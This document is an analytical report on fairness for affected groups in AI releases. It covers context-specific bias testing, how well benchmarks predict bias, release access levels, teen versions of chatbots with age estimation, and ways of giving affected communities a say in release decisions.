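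As with gender in lending and medicine, the employer wants the model to ignore race, but the clinic needs it to consider skin tone. The same cancer can look different on dark and light skin, so a test that rewards the model for ignoring race would suit the employer but could mislead the clinic.

Evidence is also harder for the clinic to get, because it needs real biopsy results, whereas an employer can invent as many pairs of applications as it likes. Suppose the clinic sees 40 patients with skin cancer a year, four of whom have dark skin, and the model misses 5% of cancers on light skin and 25% on dark skin. The model has a 32% chance of catching all four cancers on dark skin, in which case a year of careful checking would reveal no problem. The clinic would need images from many hospitals. Until it has them, it could use the model only for patients with light skin and send everyone else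 straight to a dermatologist. That would protect those other patients only if they could get an appointment soon, rather than in six months.

### Whether standard tests predict bias in real uses

A context-specific evaluation for each of these uses takes much more work than running a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The extra work makes sense only if benchmarks are a poor guide to real uses. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Bias in Language Models* for one kind of bias, the association of jobs with men or women.

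They adapted their standard tests from existing benchmarks. In one task, the model is given a sentence in which a physician hired a secretary because "he" was overwhelmed with clients, and has to identify who "he" refers to. A biased model does worse when the pronoun is "she". In another task, the model continues a fragment such as "accountant is", and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to male and female words.

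For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a certain job, profiles of imaginary customers, and reading exercises for people learning English. Each Llama 2 model wrote 30 texts per task for each of 40 jobs, and the researchers used the pronouns to classify each text as being about a man or a woman. They calculated three measures, which can disagree about the same model. Half of the 40 jobs are mostly done by women, so three imaginary models would score like this:

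| What the model writes | Stereotype | Distance from an even split | Lean towards men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women equally often for every job | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only women, whatever the job | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Women for "female" jobs, men for "male" jobs | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Of the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on the standard test by all three measures. When the same measures were applied to three realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons. Choosing a model at random would have been right in three of the nine on average. The four Flan-PaLM models from Google showed a similar pattern.

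Nine related comparisons of three models from 2022 and 2023 can't prove that benchmarks contain no useful information. Lum and colleagues also wrote their own prompts instead of collecting them from real users. But a developer who offers a benchmark score as evidence that a product is fair should show some connection between the two, and Lum and colleagues found none.

Their results also complicate approving models use by use. The realistic tasks mostly produced conflicting results, although each involved writing a short text about someone with a given job. If good results on bedtime stories are a poor predictor of results on reading exercises, "writing educational material" may be too broad a use to approve, and the list of uses to test becomes very long.

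### Better benchmarks

Benchmarks could be closer to real uses than they are. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for risks the designers defined in advance, 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates, and 68% use single exchanges instead of longer conversations. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

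Yu and colleagues recommend multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of the self-harm requests in one benchmark and 84.8% of the sexual ones, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. Sexual requests were also about 120 times as common in a collection of real conversations. By this formula, the model would produce unwanted sexual content about 900 times in 100,000 requests and unwanted self-harm content about once. (The figure they print for sexual content is lower and doesn't match the formula.) The calculation doesn't show which problem is worse, because one answer about self-harm could lead to a death. They therefore also want benchmarks to weigh severity.

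A small example covers one group, teenagers in the United States with mental health problems. Some test users say directly that they are in trouble, while others hint at it, put it into a role-play or reveal it over several messages. The severity of each problem comes from an established clinical scale. A language model graded the replies, and its grades matched an expert's exactly on 77% of 30 sampled items. Thirty items are too few for much confidence in small differences.

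In scenarios about suicide attempts, the estimated potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, although both models fell below the standard for a good reply in 12.5% of cases. The estimates differ because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These estimates can help a regulator decide which company to visit first, but the 12.5% failure rate is more useful to a parent choosing between chatbots.

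### Levels of access

An approval for stated uses means little unless somebody can stop the other uses. How far the developer can do so depends mostly on how it releases the model. Solaiman arranges the options along a gradient of six levels:

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or selected examples | Change or abandon the system |
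| Staged | A smaller model or limited access first, and more later | Pause before the next stage |
| Hosted | A website or app | Monitor use, block users, withdraw the system |
| Cloud or API | A connection for building their own products | Monitor use, limit the number of requests, block users |
| Downloadable | The model's weights | Enforce a licence, if it learns of a violation |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | As for downloadable models |

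The best-known staged release is that of GPT-2, an early language model. In 2019, OpenAI released it in four sizes, from smallest to largest, over nine months, while it studied possible harms with outside partners. Delay gives researchers time to look for problems, though Solaiman notes that serious research on social effects can take weeks to years. Staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased parts secure. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

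A developer can also stage a release by user or language instead of model size, as Google did when it restored Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people for paying subscribers in English. Speakers of other languages don't get an untested version this way, but they also have to wait longer for one that works well.

*Gated access* means that the developer chooses who can use the model. For example, it could approve only hospitals that have tested the model on their own patients. Gating works fairly well for a hosted model, because the developer can revoke access. If the weights are downloadable, an approved user can pass on a copy, so gating makes unapproved access harder but doesn't prevent it.

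Developers also publish usage policies that forbid certain uses. Some include these restrictions in the model's licence, as the developers of Stable Diffusion and the language model BLOOM did. The owner then has to find violations and pay to pursue them. Even if a policy forbids ranking job applicants, a recruiter can still paste 50 CVs into a chatbot to rank them, and the rejected applicants will not know. A company that hosts the chatbot might notice, but nobody monitors a copy that runs on the recruiter's own computer.

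Developers can limit a system by region, either by blocking internet addresses or through terms of use. This lets them follow local law or keep the system out of places where they haven't tested it. Solaiman gives the example of a region at war, where blocking access could prevent disinformation but would also stop everyone else there from using the system. Regional limits also don't account for differences between groups within a country. A French version tuned to the average French user may still suit a religious minority in France badly.

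### Availability and usable access

Solaiman and colleagues argue that release decisions focus too much on what is available and too little on who can use it. They group the obstacles into resources (such as hardware), technical usability (such as a simple interface) and utility (including whether the model works in the user's language). Anyone with the right computers could run Llama 3.1 405B, but its documentation lists only eight languages, not including Zulu. A Zulu speaker may get more from a closed model that handles Zulu and has a free website.

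The same distinction applies to harm. If an image model is downloadable but complicated to use, mainly people with technical skills can misuse it. Once somebody builds a simple app on top of it, far more people can. Solaiman and colleagues point to apps for making sexual images of people without their consent, which minors have both used and been harmed by. A developer who relies on high hardware costs to limit misuse also has to expect those costs to fall. Small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 already run on a personal computer.

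### A separate version for minors

ChatGPT's version for users aged 13 to 17 is probably the largest current experiment in treating one group differently. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company launched it in August with extra safeguards on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, tools that guide pupils through homework, and alerts to parents in some high-risk situations. Users get this version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18.

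The software uses information such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they are active and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the method "is not perfect". If the software puts adults in the teenage version, they can send a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona, which deletes it within seven days.

The software misclassifies both minors and adults. In early 2026, before the teenage version existed, The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it had classed about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in teen mode who saw the checks as an invasion of privacy.

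Suppose 100,000 of a million users are minors, and the software misses 12% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The teenage version then has 88,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so about a third of its users are adults, while 12,000 minors have the adult version. A stricter cutoff would catch more of those minors but also restrict more adults. Adults who are wrongly flagged have a reason to correct the mistake, while a 15-year-old who gets the adult version may prefer to keep it.

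Software that estimates age from a face has improved quickly. NIST, the US standards institute, reported in 2014 that the best software was wrong by 4.3 years on average. It now also tests a rule under which anyone who looks younger than 25 has to prove their age. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported that software from the first six companies in the test wrongly passed between 4.7% and 35.3% of under-age people in 2024. The best result in a later update was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The low error rate is partly due to the wide margin between 18 and 25, which also means that most adults aged 18 to 24 have to show a document.

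The margin is justified because age-estimation software can mistake minors for adults. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) found that a model overestimated the ages of younger people on every dataset. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that software could take a typical 17-year-old for someone over 20, or for a child of 13 or 14.

An age check can block almost all minors if its designers accept that it will also block many adults. *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026) estimated age from photographs of the back of the hand. At the strict setting it recommends, 0.9% of minors and 48% of adults passed. Averaging four photographs reduced the share of minors who passed to zero without letting more adults through. The paper found no significant difference in accuracy between skin tones.

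Even perfect age estimates would help only if the teenage version were safer. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 test prompts before and after the launch. The new version refused explicit sexual role-play, as OpenAI had promised, but failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

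OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have happened before its parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That could explain why some testers received no parental alerts, another failure the Youth AI Safety Institute reported. It doesn't obviously explain the missed referrals or the adult accounts. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests.

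### Objections and replies

People use general assistants for all kinds of tasks, and they will ask a chatbot about chest pain whether or not its developer has approved it for medicine. A notice forbidding medical use does little to stop them and mostly affects who is blamed if the advice causes harm.

The developer can reply that some uses are much more common than others, so it can test the common ones first. Suppose 20 topics in ten languages make up 95% of conversations. If each combination needs 3,000 graded answers, as a safety case for a single language might, the developer has to grade 600,000 answers. At $5 each, that costs $3 million, which a company with a billion users can afford. But speakers of rare languages and people with unusual needs are more likely to be in the other 5%, so this method tests the uses of small groups last. The developer could reserve part of the budget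 for these groups, or limit the riskiest features in languages it hasn't tested.

Downloadable weights are harder to control because the developer cannot recall them. Taking the files off a hosting website makes them harder to find, but existing copies keep working. Users can also remove safeguards by training the model further, sometimes without meaning to. Releasing weights therefore amounts to approving every use at once, so any limits must be set before the release or by laws that bind whoever deploys the model. A developer can host the model first and publish the weights only after studying how people use it. Weights may still be worth publishing, because a hospital that runs its own copy can keep patients' data on its premises and adapt the model to local needs, and nobody else can change the version it has tested.

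Approval by use also moves much of the testing to the companies that build products on a model, and a recruitment firm with 12 employees may not know how to do it. Some tests are easy, though. Lum and colleagues' bedtime-story test counts the pronouns in 1,200 short stories per model, and a developer could package it so that customers can run it by pressing a button. Testing for missed cancers is harder because it takes medical records and statistical skill. For uses like that, hospitals could share one test set, and a clinic that can't test the model or buy a tested version shouldn't use it.

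The objection most relevant to groups is that a restriction can deny them a benefit. Yu and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.4 million US teenagers have used generative AI for mental health advice. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safer. If it did, some would talk to a parent or a counsellor, but others would lie about their age, switch to a worse chatbot or tell nobody. Failing to refer one in four users who need crisis support is serious, but whether a ban would help depends on what the other three would do without the chatbot, which the institute's test can't measure. A restricted version that always gives a crisis line's number seems better than exclusion if it works as advertised.

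Limits have worked best when the developer hosts the system and the harm is easy to recognise. Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a language model, within three days, after critics pointed out risks such as disinformation. Google switched off Gemini's pictures of people. Both companies could do this because the systems ran on their own servers. The refusal of sexual role-play with teenagers also held up in testing. It is much less clear whether GPT-2's staged release prevented any harm, because nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had released the largest version immediately.

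There is less evidence that limits protect groups from subtler harms, such as worse answers in their language. A developer who finds such a gap can switch the feature off for that language, keep it with a warning, or leave it unchanged while working on a fix. The developer can test how often the answers are wrong, but speakers of the language may know better what they would do without the feature.

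## Giving affected groups a say in release decisions

Speakers of a minority language can tell a developer whether they would see a doctor, search the web or do nothing if a chatbot stopped answering their medical questions. They can also help make choices that mathematics can't settle, such as which fairness measure matters most for a particular use, or whether a chatbot is safe enough if 8 in 10,000 users are seriously harmed.

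*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives a reason to involve other people even if a developer is sure it knows the right answer. Gabriel draws on John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about how to live, even when they share the same evidence and arguments. Even a developer who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone of it, so building the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it, which Gabriel warns could lead to domination.

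Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles for AI. People need to agree only on the rules for AI, and they can do so for different reasons, which Rawls called an "overlapping consensus". For example, a Catholic and an atheist can both insist that a chatbot must not recommend a fatal dose. Gabriel thinks human rights might provide such a consensus worldwide. However, rights against being harmed have wide support but give developers limited guidance, while rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support. A consensus on rights against harm would forbid a chatbot from inciting violence, but would not settle whether to release a medical chatbot that helps most users and endangers a few.

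### Advice, rules and vetoes

A developer can give affected people very different amounts of power. It can consult them, which means hearing their views and then deciding alone. It can let them write rules and commit to training or testing the model by those rules. Or it can give them a veto, so that it can't release the model without their agreement. A dozen people with a veto would have more power than 10,000 who are only consulted.

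*Voices in the Loop* (2026), a survey of participatory AI projects, includes a project only if public documents show how affected people can influence decisions, such as those about the conditions of deployment. It excludes user testing that doesn't influence any decision. By this standard, raters paid to label answers count as participants only if they also have some say in how the developer uses the labels.

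### What the trials changed

The best-documented trial let members of the public write a model's rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) recruited 1,002 US adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers cut the 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and any they considered irrelevant.

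Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.77, and one with 100% and 70% scores 0.70. The cutoff was about 0.72, so a statement needed the support of at least about 72% of each group to pass. The researchers chose this cutoff so that the public's "constitution" would have 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

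About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model trained on the public's version was about as capable as the other and less biased on all nine traits in a standard test. This is some evidence that public input need not make a model worse for minorities, but Huang and colleagues could not measure directly how well either model followed its principles. The bias result also comes from a benchmark, and Lum and colleagues found no sign that benchmarks of gender bias predict bias in realistic tasks.

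In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) focused on historically marginalised people. They held eight 90-minute focus groups in the United States with 44 participants who were women, Latino, African American or Southeast Asian. A moderator led each group through conversations that the researchers had chosen for being neither clearly harmless nor clearly toxic.

In one example, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks a chatbot about a scholarship for a computing doctorate. The chatbot says the user would probably be eligible. When the user mentions five years of work as a software engineer, it replies that they are "no longer considered underprivileged". A toxicity filter would probably not flag this reply, but a participant worried that such an answer could discourage someone from going to university.

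The researchers turned the discussions into 38 rules. Of these, 21% concerned impartiality, compared with 4% of the rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind research chatbot, and none of the published rules for Claude and Llama 2. However, participants did not write the rules themselves or have to agree on them, and Bergman and colleagues leave open whether a model that followed them would do less harm. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) extends this kind of work to testing health chatbots. Community members helped create the test data and the categories for judging answers.

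OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) came closer to products that people use. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several contentious prompts. To compare their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI had a language model apply the document to the same answers. Its results matched the participants' rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest as impractical or wrong in principle. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

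The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gives participants more time and information. According to its *People Shaping AI*, the lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India in November 2025 to discuss AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Its partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants received balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, but less so if the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries wanted agents to ask users about their culture instead of guessing it from location or language.

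This forum built on earlier ones that Meta ran with Stanford, including one with more than 1,500 people in four countries (Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024)). The lab planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

The published accounts of these four trials report no case in which participants delayed, narrowed or blocked a release. Their input changed a research model and some of OpenAI's written rules, and companies learned from it what people think. All of this input concerned how a model should behave, and the companies still decided whether the model was good enough to release, and for whom.

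### Choosing without knowing one's place

Rawls also proposed a thought experiment for finding fair principles, in which people choose the rules for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in it. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues turned this into five experiments with 2,508 people (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2023).

Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with three other players (in fact computer programs) and an AI assistant. Some positions were much better than others. The participant chose whether the assistant should help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who were already doing well. Only some participants knew their own position when they chose.

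In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were significantly more likely to choose the rule that helped the worst-off. In the second study, with 890 participants, their odds of choosing it were 2.6 times as high. For example, if half of the participants who knew their position had chosen that rule, about 72% of those behind the veil would have. When the researchers then moved people to a position where helping the worst-off would disadvantage them, 66% of those who had chosen the rule behind the veil kept it, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their position.

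The effect was not significant in the fifth study, which labelled the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them. That study was small, but the wording may have caused part of the effect in the others. Results from a game about trees are also a weak guide to decisions about missed cancers.

Still, a panel could use the method as an exercise. Version X of the medical chatbot exposes majority-language users to a risk of 4 in 10,000 and minority-language users to a risk of 14 in 10,000, while version Y exposes everyone to a risk of 8 in 10,000. Panel members would imagine that they might speak either language, with odds that match each group's share of users. Their average risk would then be 5 in 10,000 with X and 8 in 10,000 with Y. Members who wanted only to protect themselves would therefore choose X, so a vote for Y would suggest that a member cared about the minority's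 higher risk.

### Letting the public set the limit

Some researchers want the public to help set release limits as well as rules of behaviour. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) treats the thresholds a model should meet before release as suited to community governance because they depend on values, but excludes technical choices such as a network's structure. The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). She proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity, is independent of AI companies and national governments, and could slow the development of dangerous systems.

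Governments have already involved the public in making fairly technical rules. *AI-Voyager* (2026) gives the examples of Finland, which collected ideas online for a law on off-road traffic, and Taiwan, which used Polis to find points of agreement between opinion groups. Snohomish County in Washington State asked 40 randomly chosen residents how its local government should use AI. They met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

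An ordinary opinion poll would be a poor way to set a limit. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. That result shows strong demand for standards, but not how strict they should be. A question such as "Is a risk of 14 in 10,000 acceptable?" is hard to answer sensibly without knowing that the risk is 10 in 10,000 if nobody releases the chatbot.

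People also need to consider the trade-offs in what they choose. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents negotiated a policy on behalf of simulated people. Everyone was quickly satisfied when the agents wrote a policy in words, and real disagreement appeared only when the agents had to divide a fixed budget between four priorities. A panel therefore decides much more when it chooses between X, Y and withholding the chatbot, knowing how many people would be harmed under each, than when it endorses "strong protection for minorities".

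Dinan and colleagues recommend that researchers who must decide on a release themselves weigh benefits, harms and conflicting values case by case. They also ask researchers to allow for uncertainty about how a model will behave, how people will misuse it, how it will affect society and how values will change. They prefer to base safety on resilience, meaning the ability of users and developers to anticipate new threats and changing values. A public limit should therefore have a review date, because people may judge a system differently after living with it for a year.

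### Participation as decoration

Critics suspect that companies care more about appearing to have public approval than about the public's advice. *The urban right to AI* (2026) warns that organisations can adopt whatever community input suits them while keeping control of the agenda and the technology. *Participatory AI* (2025) found that, in fields such as manufacturing and agriculture, researchers usually keep the technical choices to themselves even in projects with substantial public involvement.

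The Stanford forum shows why the suspicion is reasonable. Cohere's chief AI officer said that the participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". That may well be true, but a company can say it without changing anything. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which ran some of Meta's forums, reports that they were feasible and produced concrete recommendations. But BIT has an interest in the forums' success, and a recommendation has an effect only if the company acts on it.

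Some of the trials were serious efforts. Anthropic's public constitution measurably changed a model, and OpenAI published its data and acknowledged that it had turned some proposals down. But each company decided which questions to ask and which answers to accept. OpenAI was least willing to change the rules at the top of its hierarchy, which override the others, so participants had the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI's reluctance may be sensible, because 1,000 people who judge single conversations can't see a risk such as mass manipulation.

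### Unequal voices

Deliberation can reproduce the inequalities it is supposed to correct. As Anthis and colleagues note, critics have long argued that people with more status and information have an advantage in discussions. A doctor and a patient who left school at 14 may have equal votes on a panel, but the doctor will probably speak more and persuade more people.

AI tools may reduce this problem. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, collects each member's opinion, drafts statements for the group and takes members' criticisms into account. According to Anthis and colleagues, participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators. People who hate speaking in public can contribute in writing.

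AI tools can also add new inequalities. In 5,947 simulated deliberations, Anthis and colleagues found that people had more influence over the result if they told their agent to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or were based on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four rival models. A group whose members know how to instruct an agent, or can pay for the best one, would have an unfair advantage.

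The researchers then asked 746 real people to try three methods: taking part in a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Most preferred to take part themselves, but sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation. Agents may therefore be useful when people can't attend.

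The STELA study dealt with unequal status more simply, by giving each community its own focus groups, so Southeast Asian participants didn't have to justify their objections to people who had never faced the same stereotypes. A release panel could meet in separate groups first and then together.

### Who takes part

Small panels can easily miss small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random assembly of 40 people has a 45% chance of including none of its members. A random sample of 1,002 would include about 20, but 1,002 people are too many for one conversation. Organisers can instead reserve seats for groups that a system puts at special risk and fill those seats by lot from within each group. The panel then no longer mirrors the population, but that is acceptable if its task is to find out who might be harmed.

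Some selection rules exclude people whose views matter. Huang and colleagues left out people who knew nothing about generative AI, although a hospital's chatbot may affect them too. OpenAI included South Africans in its sample but required everyone to read English. This excluded Zulu speakers who read no English, even though they depend most on how well the chatbot works in Zulu.

Sampling alone doesn't show whether discussion helps people form a considered view. In *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes an October 2025 deliberation on Colorado's AI law, for which it compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with control groups of 273 and 67 people. Control groups help researchers separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of outside events, such as a scandal in the news that week.

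National panels are a problem for systems released worldwide, because a panel of Americans has no obvious right to accept a risk on behalf of people in Kenya. CIP asks people around the world about AI through its Global Dialogues, but Gabriel's point about human rights applies here. A worldwide panel could probably agree on a few prohibitions but would struggle with the rest. For differences that depend on language or local health care, each country or language community could decide whether to switch on a feature for its own members. This works only while the developer hosts the model, so the developer would need to consult much more widely before publishing the weights.

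### Majorities and vetoes

The most serious objection is that a fair vote can still go against the people most at risk of harm. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI as a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants would govern everyone. Multiplying the agreement rates of different opinion groups gives some protection, but only to the groups that the software finds. Suppose a religious minority makes up 5% of each of the two opinion groups, and all its members reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and easily passes.

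Release decisions have the same problem. Suppose the medical chatbot's 900,000 majority-language users and 100,000 minority-language users vote, and each person wants the lowest risk for their own group:

| Voting rule | Result | People harmed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of all users decides | X | 500 |
| A majority decides, but either group can block a version that makes it less safe than having no chatbot | Y | 800 |
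| Either group can block any version that isn't its favourite | Withholding | 1,000 |

The limited veto protects the minority and still allows a release that helps everybody. But like any rule against leaving a group worse off, it leads to more people being harmed than under X, and it can let a tiny added risk to one group block a version that greatly helps the other. Somebody would need the power to overrule a veto in such a case, or to make the company fix the minority's version first.

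A group veto also requires deciding who speaks for the group. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the communities in their study are large and varied. Older speakers of a minority language may want the chatbot because they live far from a clinic, while younger ones may be happy to use it in the majority language. Members chosen by lot are more likely to reflect such differences than a single organisation that claims to represent everyone.

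Community members can also want things they have no right to impose. The experts who reviewed the STELA rules found some tension with human rights and legal standards. Rights should therefore limit what a panel can approve, just as they limit what a company can do.

### A process with real force

A process that could change a release has to start before the company announces a date. Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk management standards already include communication and consultation at every stage. Time is a difficulty, however. SecureBio had less than three weeks between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, which is too little time to recruit, inform and consult a new panel for every model. But a standing panel could set limits once a year, and the company could check each new model against them in days. The panel would need to meet again only if a model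 failed or had a new kind of use.

For the medical chatbot, an independent body might choose a panel of 60 people by lot, with half the seats reserved for speakers of languages in which earlier versions did badly. If each member served 25 hours, about as long as the residents of Snohomish County did, and received the $75 an hour that STELA paid, the fees would come to $112,500. Translation, facilitation and staff would add a good deal, but a large developer could afford the total. If all developers paid into a common fund, the panel would not depend on the company it was judging.

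The panel would set its limits before seeing any results. It would then need the results for each language, the estimated risk without the chatbot, and the versions the company could release instead. Some evidence, such as a method for getting around the safeguards, would have to stay secret. Panel members could see it if they were bound to keep it confidential, or independent testers could see it and answer the panel's questions.

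The company would have to follow the panel's decision or publish its reasons for refusing. A group that loses could then check whether the company considered its evidence, and use the answer in its next complaint. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a related measure for models trained on brain data: developers should give an explicit, reviewable rationale for the type of release they choose. It also calls for early participation and permanent forums that include disabled and neurodivergent people.

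An appeals process would let people outside the panel challenge a release. Suppose nurses notice after three months that the chatbot confuses two drugs in one language. They could take their records to a regulator with the power to suspend medical answers in that language until the company fixes the error. The company should be able to appeal too, for instance if a veto rests on a mistake about the test results. The powers to suspend and to hear appeals would have to come from law, because companies would be most likely to break a voluntary promise when a rival was about to release a competing model.
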